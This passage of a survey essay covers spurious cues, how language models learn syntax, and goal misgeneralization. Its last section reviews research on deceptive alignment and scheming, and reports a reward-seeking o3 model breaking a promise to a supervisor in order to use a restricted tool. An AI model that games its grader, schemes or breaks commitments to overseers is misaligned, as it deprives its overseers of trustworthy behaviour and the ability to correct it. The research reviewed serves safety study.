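| Parity | refitted on the skewed data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.56 |
| Parity | refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |
| Staircase | original | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.79 |
| Staircase | refitted on the skewed data | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Staircase | refitted on balanced data | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

The ratios of 57 and 17 are approximate, because a cue weight that rounds to 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. The parity ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 38 to 115, but the cue has almost no weight left at either end of that range.

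Refitting on the skewed data also raised the ratio, which is more surprising. This may be partly because the original last layer gave the cue a large weight before the core feature was available, whereas a new last layer has both features from the start. Qiu and colleagues also mention using heavy L1 regularisation when they refit on training data. This penalty grows with the absolute size of each weight and tends to remove weights that reduce the loss only slightly, as the cue weights do once the core feature explains every label.

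Held-out data can help even if it isn't perfectly balanced. Because the log-odds rise steeply near λ = 1, the first few minority examples make the most difference. In the large-margin limit, raising the minority share from 1% to 5% lowers the best cue margin by 0.83, while raising it from 46% to 50% lowers it by only 0.08. The network also benefits more when its core margin is small, because the cue then influences its predictions more. Qiu and colleagues saw both patterns in their experiments.

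Refitting cannot supply core features that the hidden layer never learned, so it recovered only part of the loss on the two datasets with deliberately difficult cues. It also leaves the cue neurons in place. If someone later retrained the last layer on skewed data, the cue would probably regain its weight quickly, because the network wouldn't have to learn it again.

### Group balance and scarce data

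Tyler LaBonte, Vidya Muthukumar and Abhishek Kumar reported in 2023 that refitting the last layer improves worst-group accuracy even when the held-out examples are as imbalanced as the training set, which they called a "free lunch". LaBonte and Muthukumar later tried to explain this result with other colleagues in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill et al., 2025).

Their initial hypothesis was about neural collapse, in which the final hidden-layer outputs for all training examples of a class converge to the same point. The majority would largely determine its location, so the original last layer would be biased. Held-out examples do not collapse, so a new last layer trained on them could find a wide-margin boundary that ignores the cue.

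The evidence went against this. On Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, collapse did not seem to happen within the usual number of epochs. The new last layer also approached the widest-margin boundary extremely slowly, as expected from the logarithmic rates above.

Hill and colleagues found strong evidence for a simpler explanation, that the held-out data had better group balance. When the held-out set was as imbalanced as the training set, refitting brought no improvement over ordinary training. Worst-group accuracy rose drastically with better balance and fell with worse balance. When they matched the balance and the amount of data, the worst-group accuracy of refitted networks closely followed that of fully trained ones, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

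This seems to conflict with the gain that Qiu and colleagues saw when refitting on skewed data. The results may differ because Hill and colleagues used no regularisation when refitting. Their networks also started from pretrained weights and worked with real images and text. The ratio of core to cue weights can also rise without changing any of the network's decisions. For a practitioner with data like Waterbirds or CivilComments, Hill and colleagues' result is more relevant.

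Some versions of the method need no group labels for the held-out data but, according to Hill and colleagues, still work mainly by improving group balance indirectly. One version samples the classes equally. On Waterbirds, this would raise the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5%, because waterbirds are the smaller class. Another, automatic feature reweighting, gives more weight to examples where the original network assigns a low probability to the correct label. This can give minority examples more weight because a retained cue lowers the network's confidence on them, even when the network classifies them correctly.

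Full balancing requires group labels and enough minority examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five correction methods, including deep feature reweighting, under conditions meant to resemble medical imaging. Data was very scarce, and the spurious correlation was extremely strong, including in the validation set used to choose the settings, where it was just as strong.

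The researchers ran the methods that need group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from an automatic tool, Spectral Relevance Analysis. This tool maps the regions of each image that influenced the network's decision, then clusters the maps to find groups of images that the network classifies in different ways. It worked poorly when the features were complex or the minority was very small. Even with correct labels, the validation set had too few minority examples to choose settings reliably.

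Even a standard dataset can provide few images for a balanced set. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains about 11 waterbirds on land, so a balanced set drawn from it would have about 45 images. The new last layer would have to fit about 2,000 weights to those images.

In these tests, methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than deep feature reweighting and the other standard baseline, which trains on the worst group's loss. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It alters training images just enough to change the network's decision, then adds them to the training set so that the cue no longer predicts the label in that set. Unlike the other four methods, it doesn't need group labels.

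## Do language models learn surface heuristics before syntax?

Language models often learn simple patterns in the words before they learn grammatical structure, although the order varies with the task and the training text. Showing that the simple patterns cause a delay is much harder, because the grammar might have taken just as long to learn without them. Qiu and colleagues could check this in their Boolean experiments by making the cue uninformative. Few studies have run the equivalent test on a language model, which is to remove or weaken the heuristic and see whether the model learns the syntax sooner.

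### A heuristic for comparing sentences

A surface heuristic relies on which words appear, or in what order, and ignores how the sentence is built. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied such heuristics in models that decide whether one sentence implies another. One of their examples is this pair:

- The actor was paid by the judge.
- The actor paid the judge.

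McCoy and colleagues use the term "lexical overlap heuristic" for the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model using this heuristic would wrongly conclude that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge". It would get the right answer if the first sentence were "The judge was paid by the actor".

In MultiNLI, a training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, 2,158 pairs support this heuristic and 261 contradict it. Where it applies, it is right 89% of the time, much like a cue with λ = 0.9. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them with a second heuristic about negation. Without those pairs, the first heuristic is right 94% of the time.

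McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to find out whether models use such heuristics, which give the right answer on only half of its pairs. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a Transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. All four were nearly always right when the heuristics were right, and mostly scored below 10% when the heuristics were wrong. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set but 0% on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object.

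BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, since the same pretrained model does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, but it seems not to have applied that knowledge to this task. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS. With these additions, the lexical overlap heuristic was right only 53% of the time. The experiment shows that the training data kept the heuristic in use, but not that the heuristic delayed the learning of syntax, because McCoy and colleagues tested only finished models.

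### How much pretraining it takes to prefer grammar

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) distinguished between whether a model represents a grammatical feature and whether it prefers to use it. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, each on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also used the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

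They then trained each model further on small classification tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted every label. In one task, for example, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while no negative sentence had either feature. In the test sentences, the two features predicted different labels. Pairing four grammatical features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks.

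When only one feature predicted the label, most models learned to use it, whether it was a surface feature or a grammatical one. Models needed about 100 million words of pretraining to learn two of the grammatical features, and less for the others. But when both kinds of feature predicted the label, models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly relied on the surface feature. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words consistently leaned towards the grammatical features, and even that model often relied on the surface feature.

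Warstadt and colleagues also replaced up to 1% of the 10,000 training examples in each task with examples that contradicted the surface feature. The more pretraining a model had, the fewer of these it needed:

| Words of pretraining | Contradicting examples needed before grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
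| about 30 billion | few or none |

When 1% of examples contradict the cue, λ = 0.99, so a well-pretrained model can overcome a very reliable cue with little data. This resembles the domino experiments, in which cues made little difference to networks pretrained on photographs. But the language results also show that representing a feature isn't enough to make a model use it over a cue.

The preference also depended on the surface feature. The models rarely relied on sentence length but strongly favoured title case as a cue.

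It is hard to say exactly when the preference changes, because Warstadt and colleagues compared separately trained models instead of following one model through training, and the 30-billion-word model had also seen other kinds of text. They also changed only the data used after pretraining, so their results show which feature a model uses but not whether surface patterns slowed the learning of grammar during pretraining.

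### A grammatical rule learned late

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, did follow models through training. They trained small Transformers from scratch on artificial English, and one of the tasks was to turn statements into questions. Take the statement "The dog that can't swim can run". There are two simple rules for making the question:

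- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?"
- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, which gives "Can the dog that can't swim run?"

The models trained only on questions formed from statements where both rules give the same result, such as "The dog can chase the cat that can't swim". Their accuracy on new statements of this kind soon levelled off, and earlier researchers had stopped training there. Average accuracy on statements where the rules differ was below 40% at that point, but rose to nearly 90% with training of up to 300,000 steps. Models of intermediate depth were the most likely to learn the hierarchical rule, while the shallowest and deepest rarely did.

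This looks odd given the Boolean results. No training question contradicts the linear rule, so λ is 1, and with a perfect cue nothing should end the delay. The explanation is that the questions made up only part of the training data. In the rest, the model had to copy statements word by word, and some of these had a clause in the middle (centre embedding), as in "The dog that can't swim can run". To predict the words of such a sentence, a model has to keep track of which verb belongs to which noun.

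Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested this explanation by changing the copied statements and leaving the questions alone. They trained 50 models on each dataset, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Every model answered the ambiguous questions perfectly. On the others, the result depended on the copied statements:

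| Copied statements | Rule used for questions |
|---|---|
| None | never hierarchical |
| All without centre embedding | never hierarchical |
| 99% without centre embedding, 1% with it | consistently linear |
| 90% with centre embedding, 10% without it | varied between runs |
| All with centre embedding | mostly hierarchical |

With mixed data, the outcome could depend on the random seed. Some runs settled on one rule and scored close to 0% or 100%, while others kept swinging between the two.

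The variety of sentence structures also mattered. When all the copied statements had centre embedding but followed fewer than five structures, the models learned those structures and did not extend the rule to others. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with at least 50, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

On the original data, every run consistently followed the linear rule by the time the training loss had levelled off, scoring 0% on examples where the two rules differ. Some runs began to use the hierarchical rule only after that. Qin and colleagues attribute this delay to competition between the two kinds of copied statement, and report that models learn one rule immediately when the data contain only one kind.

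This experiment changes the data that favour the heuristic, but it does not isolate their effect. The number of copied statements was fixed at 50,000, so removing those without centre embedding meant adding more with it. Faster learning could therefore come from stronger evidence for the hierarchical rule instead of weaker evidence for the linear one.

One comparison largely avoids this problem. Replacing just 500 of the 50,000 helpful centre-embedded statements (1%) with simpler ones made models much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule, so the simpler statements themselves seem to hinder learning of that rule. But this comparison concerns which rule a model ends up with, and Qin and colleagues do not report how learning time changes with the mixture. The linear rule also fits every training question in all of their datasets.

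### Syntactic attention in BERT

For ordinary text, the most detailed intervention is by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They trained BERT on Wikipedia and books, where its task is to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. Each layer of BERT has several attention heads, and each head sets for itself how much one word draws on another. Some heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. One may link nouns to their adjectives, for example, and another may link verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure, and they measured it in three steps:

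1. For each word and each head, they found the other word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction.
2. For each grammatical relation, they chose the head whose links matched that relation best.
3. They calculated how often the chosen heads linked a word to its grammatical parent, the word it depends on in the sentence. They used 1,000 newspaper documents with known grammatical structure.

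A separate test, BLiMP, measured grammatical ability with 67,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical (for example, one has "themselves" where the other has "himself"). The model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

In all three runs, the training loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention rose abruptly at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise quickly soon afterwards.

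This order suggests, but doesn't prove, that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention. Among 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seed, the two measures were unrelated. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP accuracy at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP accuracy at 300,000 steps |
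|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability, so the models need this kind of attention, or something closely tied to it, to learn grammar well.

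Chen and colleagues see syntactic attention as a simple strategy that the model adopts early, though one might expect it to be a difficult feature learned late. It competes with a less structured use of context, which draws on distant words with little regard to grammar. When they suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, the loss dropped sharply at about 6,000 steps, much earlier than usual. At that point, the models improved first at using long stretches of context. Removing the simple strategy therefore seemed to speed up the learning of the competing one.

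Suppressing syntactic attention for only 3,000 steps also made it appear sooner and rise more sharply than in ordinary training. The loss was slightly lower at 100,000 steps, but this advantage had disappeared by 300,000, and the differences in BLiMP accuracy were within the margin of error. Longer suppression delayed and weakened this rise, and when suppression lasted long enough, there was no clear jump. The models did worst when suppression ended during the sharp drop in loss at around 6,000 steps.

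The experiment is good evidence that strategies compete during training, but it does not show a surface heuristic delaying syntax. If anything, attention to grammar held back a less grammatical strategy.

The mechanism probably also differs from the one in the Boolean tasks, where the gradient towards the core feature weakens once the network has learned the cue. In ordinary BERT training, syntactic attention has not yet appeared at 6,000 steps, so it can't have weakened the gradient in this way. The penalty may also have helped the competing strategy directly. It pushes attention away from grammatically related words, which are often close together, so it could steer the model towards distant ones.

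In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found a similar abrupt change in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which predict the next word instead of filling in gaps. They too suppressed specialised heads during pretraining, but they did so to study how well the models' predictions matched human reading times, so their experiment doesn't show whether suppression made the models learn syntax faster.

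### Order of learning in recent studies

Several recent studies describe the order of learning without intervening on it. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) shows that models' predictions resemble the frequencies of single words and short sequences early in training, then follow those of longer sequences more closely. This is the best support for the idea that surface patterns come first, because the same progression appears in many kinds of model.

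The order is less clear when researchers test grammar directly. In *CxMP* (2026), the OLMo-2 models learned to recognise grammatical sentences relatively early but took longer to learn what particular sentence patterns mean. By contrast, *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) reports that models learned verb meanings while their syntactic accuracy was still near chance, and that this gap was widest for models trained on speech to children. The studies used different tests and training texts, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but they show that models don't learn syntax at a single point.

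Results from artificial languages are similarly mixed. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, generated sequences from tree structures and found that Transformers learned relations between nearby symbols before relations between distant ones. But in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), the models learned the most abstract pattern first, which was how whole categories of words follow one another. At that stage, they predicted sequences that never occurred in the training data. They learned the narrower restrictions on particular words later.

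In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) found that their models learned the different parts of an artificial grammar in parallel, with no fixed order. Teaching one part of the grammar before the rest improved the final result only when the model was tiny compared with the grammar.

### Experiments that change the easier pattern

The clearest sign that an easy pattern delays learning a harder one comes from a task without syntax. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues trained small Transformers to predict the next symbol in random sequences. The probability of each symbol depended only on the one before it, but these probabilities differed between sequences, so the model had to work them out from the symbols earlier in the same sequence.

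The models first gave every symbol the same probability. For a while, they then used a crude method, predicting each symbol from how often it had appeared so far. They then switched quickly to a better method, counting which symbols had followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

Edelman and colleagues then changed the training sequences so that the crude method was useless. Suppose there are two symbols and each is followed by itself 90% of the time. Both appear equally often in the long run, so knowing their frequencies doesn't help predict the next one, but guessing that the current symbol will repeat is right 90% of the time. Models trained on these sequences learned the better method sooner, even when tested on the original kind of sequence.

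This is close to the comparison with an uninformative cue in the Boolean experiments. Some doubt remains because changing the sequences can also change how informative the current symbol is. Edelman and colleagues therefore say only that the crude method may delay the better one. They contrast the crude method with the partial solutions in staircase functions, which speed up learning.

An experiment on real language suggests that relying on local patterns can help models learn. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) describes Transformers whose memory of earlier words fades throughout training, which makes them rely more on nearby words. This improved their language learning, which would be surprising if local patterns were only a distraction. Many grammatical relations link words that are close together, so local patterns may act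 less like a spurious cue and more like a first step toward learning syntax.

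## Could an agent keep a proxy goal that it learned early in training?

Small game-playing agents have kept a proxy goal when training rarely or never penalised it. In language models, however, the proxy that researchers have measured most carefully grows stronger late in training.

These agents learn by reinforcement learning. They try actions, receive a numerical reward, and become more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. A proxy goal is one that earns most of the same reward as the intended goal during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent still acts competently in a new setting but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than the intended goal. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random has a capability failure instead.

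Goal misgeneralization can occur even if the designers specify the reward perfectly, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. Better capabilities may not correct the goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using a biased estimate of what is rewarding. If the agent's model of the world improves, it pursues the wrong goal more competently.

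### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels with the coin always at the right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

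The number of coins collected understates the failure, because an agent often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent was pursuing instead by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials, so its proxy was "move right" rather than "go to the wall". But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions.

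Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels helped further. With the coin moved in 2% of levels, an agent that ignores it would lose only about 1% of the available training reward if it still hit about half of the moved coins.

A similar change was less effective in a maze game, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a proxy unless that region was quite large.

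### The argument that early proxies persist

The argument has four steps:

1. A proxy is simpler than the intended goal, or pays off more often, so the agent learns it first.
2. The proxy earns most of the reward.
3. Little pressure towards the intended goal remains.
4. The proxy survives, either in place of the intended goal or beside it.

In another game that illustrates the first step, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. The agent also came across keys before it earned any reward. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

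Evan Hubinger and colleagues made an influential version of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They consider a trained system that searches for actions serving some internal goal, which may be only a proxy for the reward. If the system comes to understand its training and wants to keep this goal, it has a reason to behave, for now, as its trainers want. It then earns full reward, so training does little to change the goal, which becomes fixed. They call this deceptive alignment.

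In a 2022 essay on the risk of AI takeover, Ajeya Cotra puts more weight on errors in human feedback. If raters make mistakes, a system that does whatever earns high ratings will score better than one that is always honest. Cotra calls this behavior "playing the training game" and argues that a system could do it whether it values reward itself or something else.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes several routes to such behaviour. In the one closest to the argument above, a proxy goal forms before the system understands its training, and the system later performs well in order to protect that goal. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for sufficiently advanced, goal-directed systems trained by standard methods. He also doubted whether good performance would stop training from altering the goal.

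In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise the related argument that scheming is likely because many more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. They reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks almost never generalise, since many more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both.

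They also reject the idea that a goal is a separate component, which training could leave untouched while improving the system's behaviour. In their view, a goal is a way of summarising behaviour. If they are right, only tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations could persist from early training. Those tendencies would still be enough to produce the CoinRun failure, but this view makes it less plausible that a system would protect its goal.

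### How far the supervised results support the argument

In CoinRun without moved coins, the proxy is a cue with λ = 1. An agent that collects every coin by running right has no reward left to gain, so the gradient towards the intended goal is zero, and more training would not close the gap. The same would be true if the agent learned the perfect proxy late, because there would still be no gradient to remove it.

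For imperfect proxies, the Boolean experiments support the first three steps, but the fourth is less certain. Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the core feature even at λ = 0.99, unless data were limited.

However, the cue could remain alongside the core feature, both in the hidden layer and as a small contribution to the output. An agent might retain a proxy in the same way, but it would not necessarily pursue that proxy as a goal. For example, it can represent the right-hand end of a level without trying to get there. If reaching that end were its goal, it would find new routes when the usual one was blocked and would pass up the coin to get there.

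*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goals only by behaviour, so an agent has a goal in a given setting if it performs the corresponding task well there, whether or not it represents the goal internally. By this standard, a supervised network that has learned the core feature rarely "pursues" the cue, because the cue changes its decisions only when the core feature is hard to recognise. A comparable agent would go for the coin when it could see the coin and run right when it could not. That would be a much milder failure than the one Carlsmith describes.

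The supervised results also can't show whether a system would protect its goal, because a network classifying strings of bits doesn't understand its training. They are relevant to how a proxy might form and last until a system gains that understanding.

### Why reward is not a label

A label gives a network the right answer even when its own answer is wrong, but a reward measures only how well the action an agent tried turned out. This can make a proxy harder to dislodge when an agent learns from rewards, as a simple calculation shows.

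Suppose that an agent chooses between two actions, one of which earns a reward of 1 and the other nothing. The intended goal always identifies the rewarded action, and a proxy identifies it with probability λ. If the agent knows only the proxy and follows it with probability p, its average reward is

λp + (1 − λ)(1 − p).

For any λ above 0.5, this keeps rising until p reaches 1. With labels and the logistic loss, by contrast, the network's confidence in the cue settles at λ. The gradient towards the intended goal, compared with its size when the agent acts at random, is

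4p(1 − p).

This is the earlier factor 4λ(1 − λ) with the agent's confidence p in place of the proxy's reliability λ. It falls from 0.36 at p = 0.9 to 0.04 at p = 0.99 and 0.004 at p = 0.999, whatever the value of λ. An imperfect proxy can therefore suppress learning almost as completely as a perfect one. The agent so rarely tries the alternative that it gets almost no evidence that the alternative is better. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the more general point that exploration determines which behaviours the reward ever evaluates.

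Real training is usually less extreme. Many algorithms reward varied actions, which keeps p below 1, and an agent may reach the intended goal by chance in a game with many steps. In CoinRun, an agent that runs right hits many of the moved coins by accident, which may help explain why 2% of levels were enough.

The closest test with a language model comes from Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each question came with a hint suggesting one of the answers, and the model earned reward only for being correct. Across training runs, they varied how often the hint was right:

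| Hint is right in training | Effect of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|
| No hints | close to none |
| 10% | close to none |
| 25% | close to none |
| 50% | model follows almost all of them |
| 75% | model follows almost all of them |
| 90% | model follows almost all of them |

With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time carries no information, while one that is right half the time is informative but unreliable. A supervised network relying only on the latter would give the suggested answer a probability of 50%, whereas these models ended up following the hint nearly always, as the calculation predicts.

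The training method makes recovery harder. It generates eight responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model follows a wrong hint 99% of the time, all eight responses will follow it 92% of the time. All eight then score zero, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that question. But each run lasted only 100 updates, so the experiment shows a proxy taking over but not whether longer training would have dislodged it.

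### When behaviour changes the data

An agent's actions affect what it experiences next, whereas a supervised dataset stays the same whatever the network predicts. An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* shows how this can first hide a proxy goal and then expose it. The agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them remain. At first it is so bad at chopping that chopping faster always earns more reward, so its experience fits both the intended goal, chopping sustainably, and the proxy, chopping as fast as possible.

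As the agent improved, it cut down all the trees in most copies of its environment. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave enough trees standing. By becoming more competent, the agent had created situations in which pursuing its proxy goal earned little reward. When the researchers allowed the regrowth rate to fall to zero, the agent still wiped out the trees, and they could not grow back.

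### Training on the exceptions

Designers can also look for situations in which pursuing a proxy conflicts with the true goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses α for the share of training levels with such a conflict, so α corresponds roughly to 1 − λ.

One theorem in the paper concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and training stops within ε of the best possible average, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere can count as sufficiently trained if α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not that it is likely, since it doesn't model which goals networks find easier to learn.

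Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three maze games, with α between 0.001% and 10%. In two of the games, ordinary training produced agents that followed the proxy until α reached about 10%. In the third, an α of about 1% was enough to prevent this, and training for much longer lowered the α needed only slightly. These results are less encouraging than those from Boolean tasks with fresh data, where exceptions making up 1% of the data were eventually enough. The weaker signal from rewards may be one reason, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

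In their alternative, an adversary selects training levels where the agent has high regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent earns. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret in the levels where the proxy fails, so it trains on more of those levels. The regret-based methods keep updating their selection throughout training, whereas Just Train Twice selects its examples once.

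A second theorem rules out goal misgeneralization on any mixture of the available levels if training comes close enough to the smallest possible worst-case regret. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, the best method, given the exact maximum reward for each level, worked at every α they tested above zero. When this method had to estimate the maximum from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests, because high rewards were rare in the levels that mattered and it underestimated what the agent could have earned there.

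The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in these rare levels. If it is wrong there, concentrating training on them could teach the agent the wrong goal.

### A proxy that grows late

Language models can learn a more general proxy goal, which is to do whatever is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency in successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

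The researchers took two copies of each version of the model and trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preferences the model follows.

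In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so the large gap comes mostly from the model becoming honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. On 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run, though the trend varied between tests. Its preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

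This is the opposite of the order in the early-proxy argument, which assumes that the intended goal determines the reward and that the proxy only usually agrees with it. With an imperfect grader, the grader's judgement always determines the reward, and doing what the developers want earns it only when the grader is right. The grader's judgement is therefore the fully reliable feature during training, and the intended behaviour resembles the imperfect cue. If the intended behaviour is also easier to learn, the supervised results suggest that the model would learn it first and turn to the grader's judgement later. This fits Cotra's argument about errors in feedback better than it fits the idea of an early proxy that becomes fixed, but Højmark and colleagues did not test this explanation.

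A perfect grader would not solve the problem, because the proxy and the intended goal would then earn the same reward in every training task. Adding varied tasks worked in CoinRun because the two goals led to different behavior in some of them. Højmark and colleagues warn that adding variety may fail here, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward does well on any task the grader scores.

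More varied training could even strengthen this proxy. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, uses a toy model to compare reasoning about reward with habits that earn reward without it. In this model, if training is varied enough, reasoning about reward prevails over the habits even if it is very rare at the start.

Arguments like these are hard to settle without measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, describes a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on different models and training set-ups.

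Soubki and colleagues use a similar approach, borrowed from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read from the output, the change in its average level during one training step is

Cov(ω, s),

where s is the amount of the trait in an output and ω is the factor by which the step changes that output's probability. A trait spreads if it tends to appear in the outputs that training reinforces, even if it does nothing to earn the reward. If that association disappears, the covariance is zero and the trait stays at its current level. To remove a proxy, training must therefore favour outputs without it, and merely ceasing to favour the proxy is not enough. The equation accounts for changes between two versions of a model but can't forecast a whole training run.

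None of this rules out that a model keeps an early proxy goal while pursuing a later one. It might seek reward for its own sake, or to keep training from removing another goal, as Hubinger and Carlsmith fear. Højmark and colleagues' test gives the same result in both cases.
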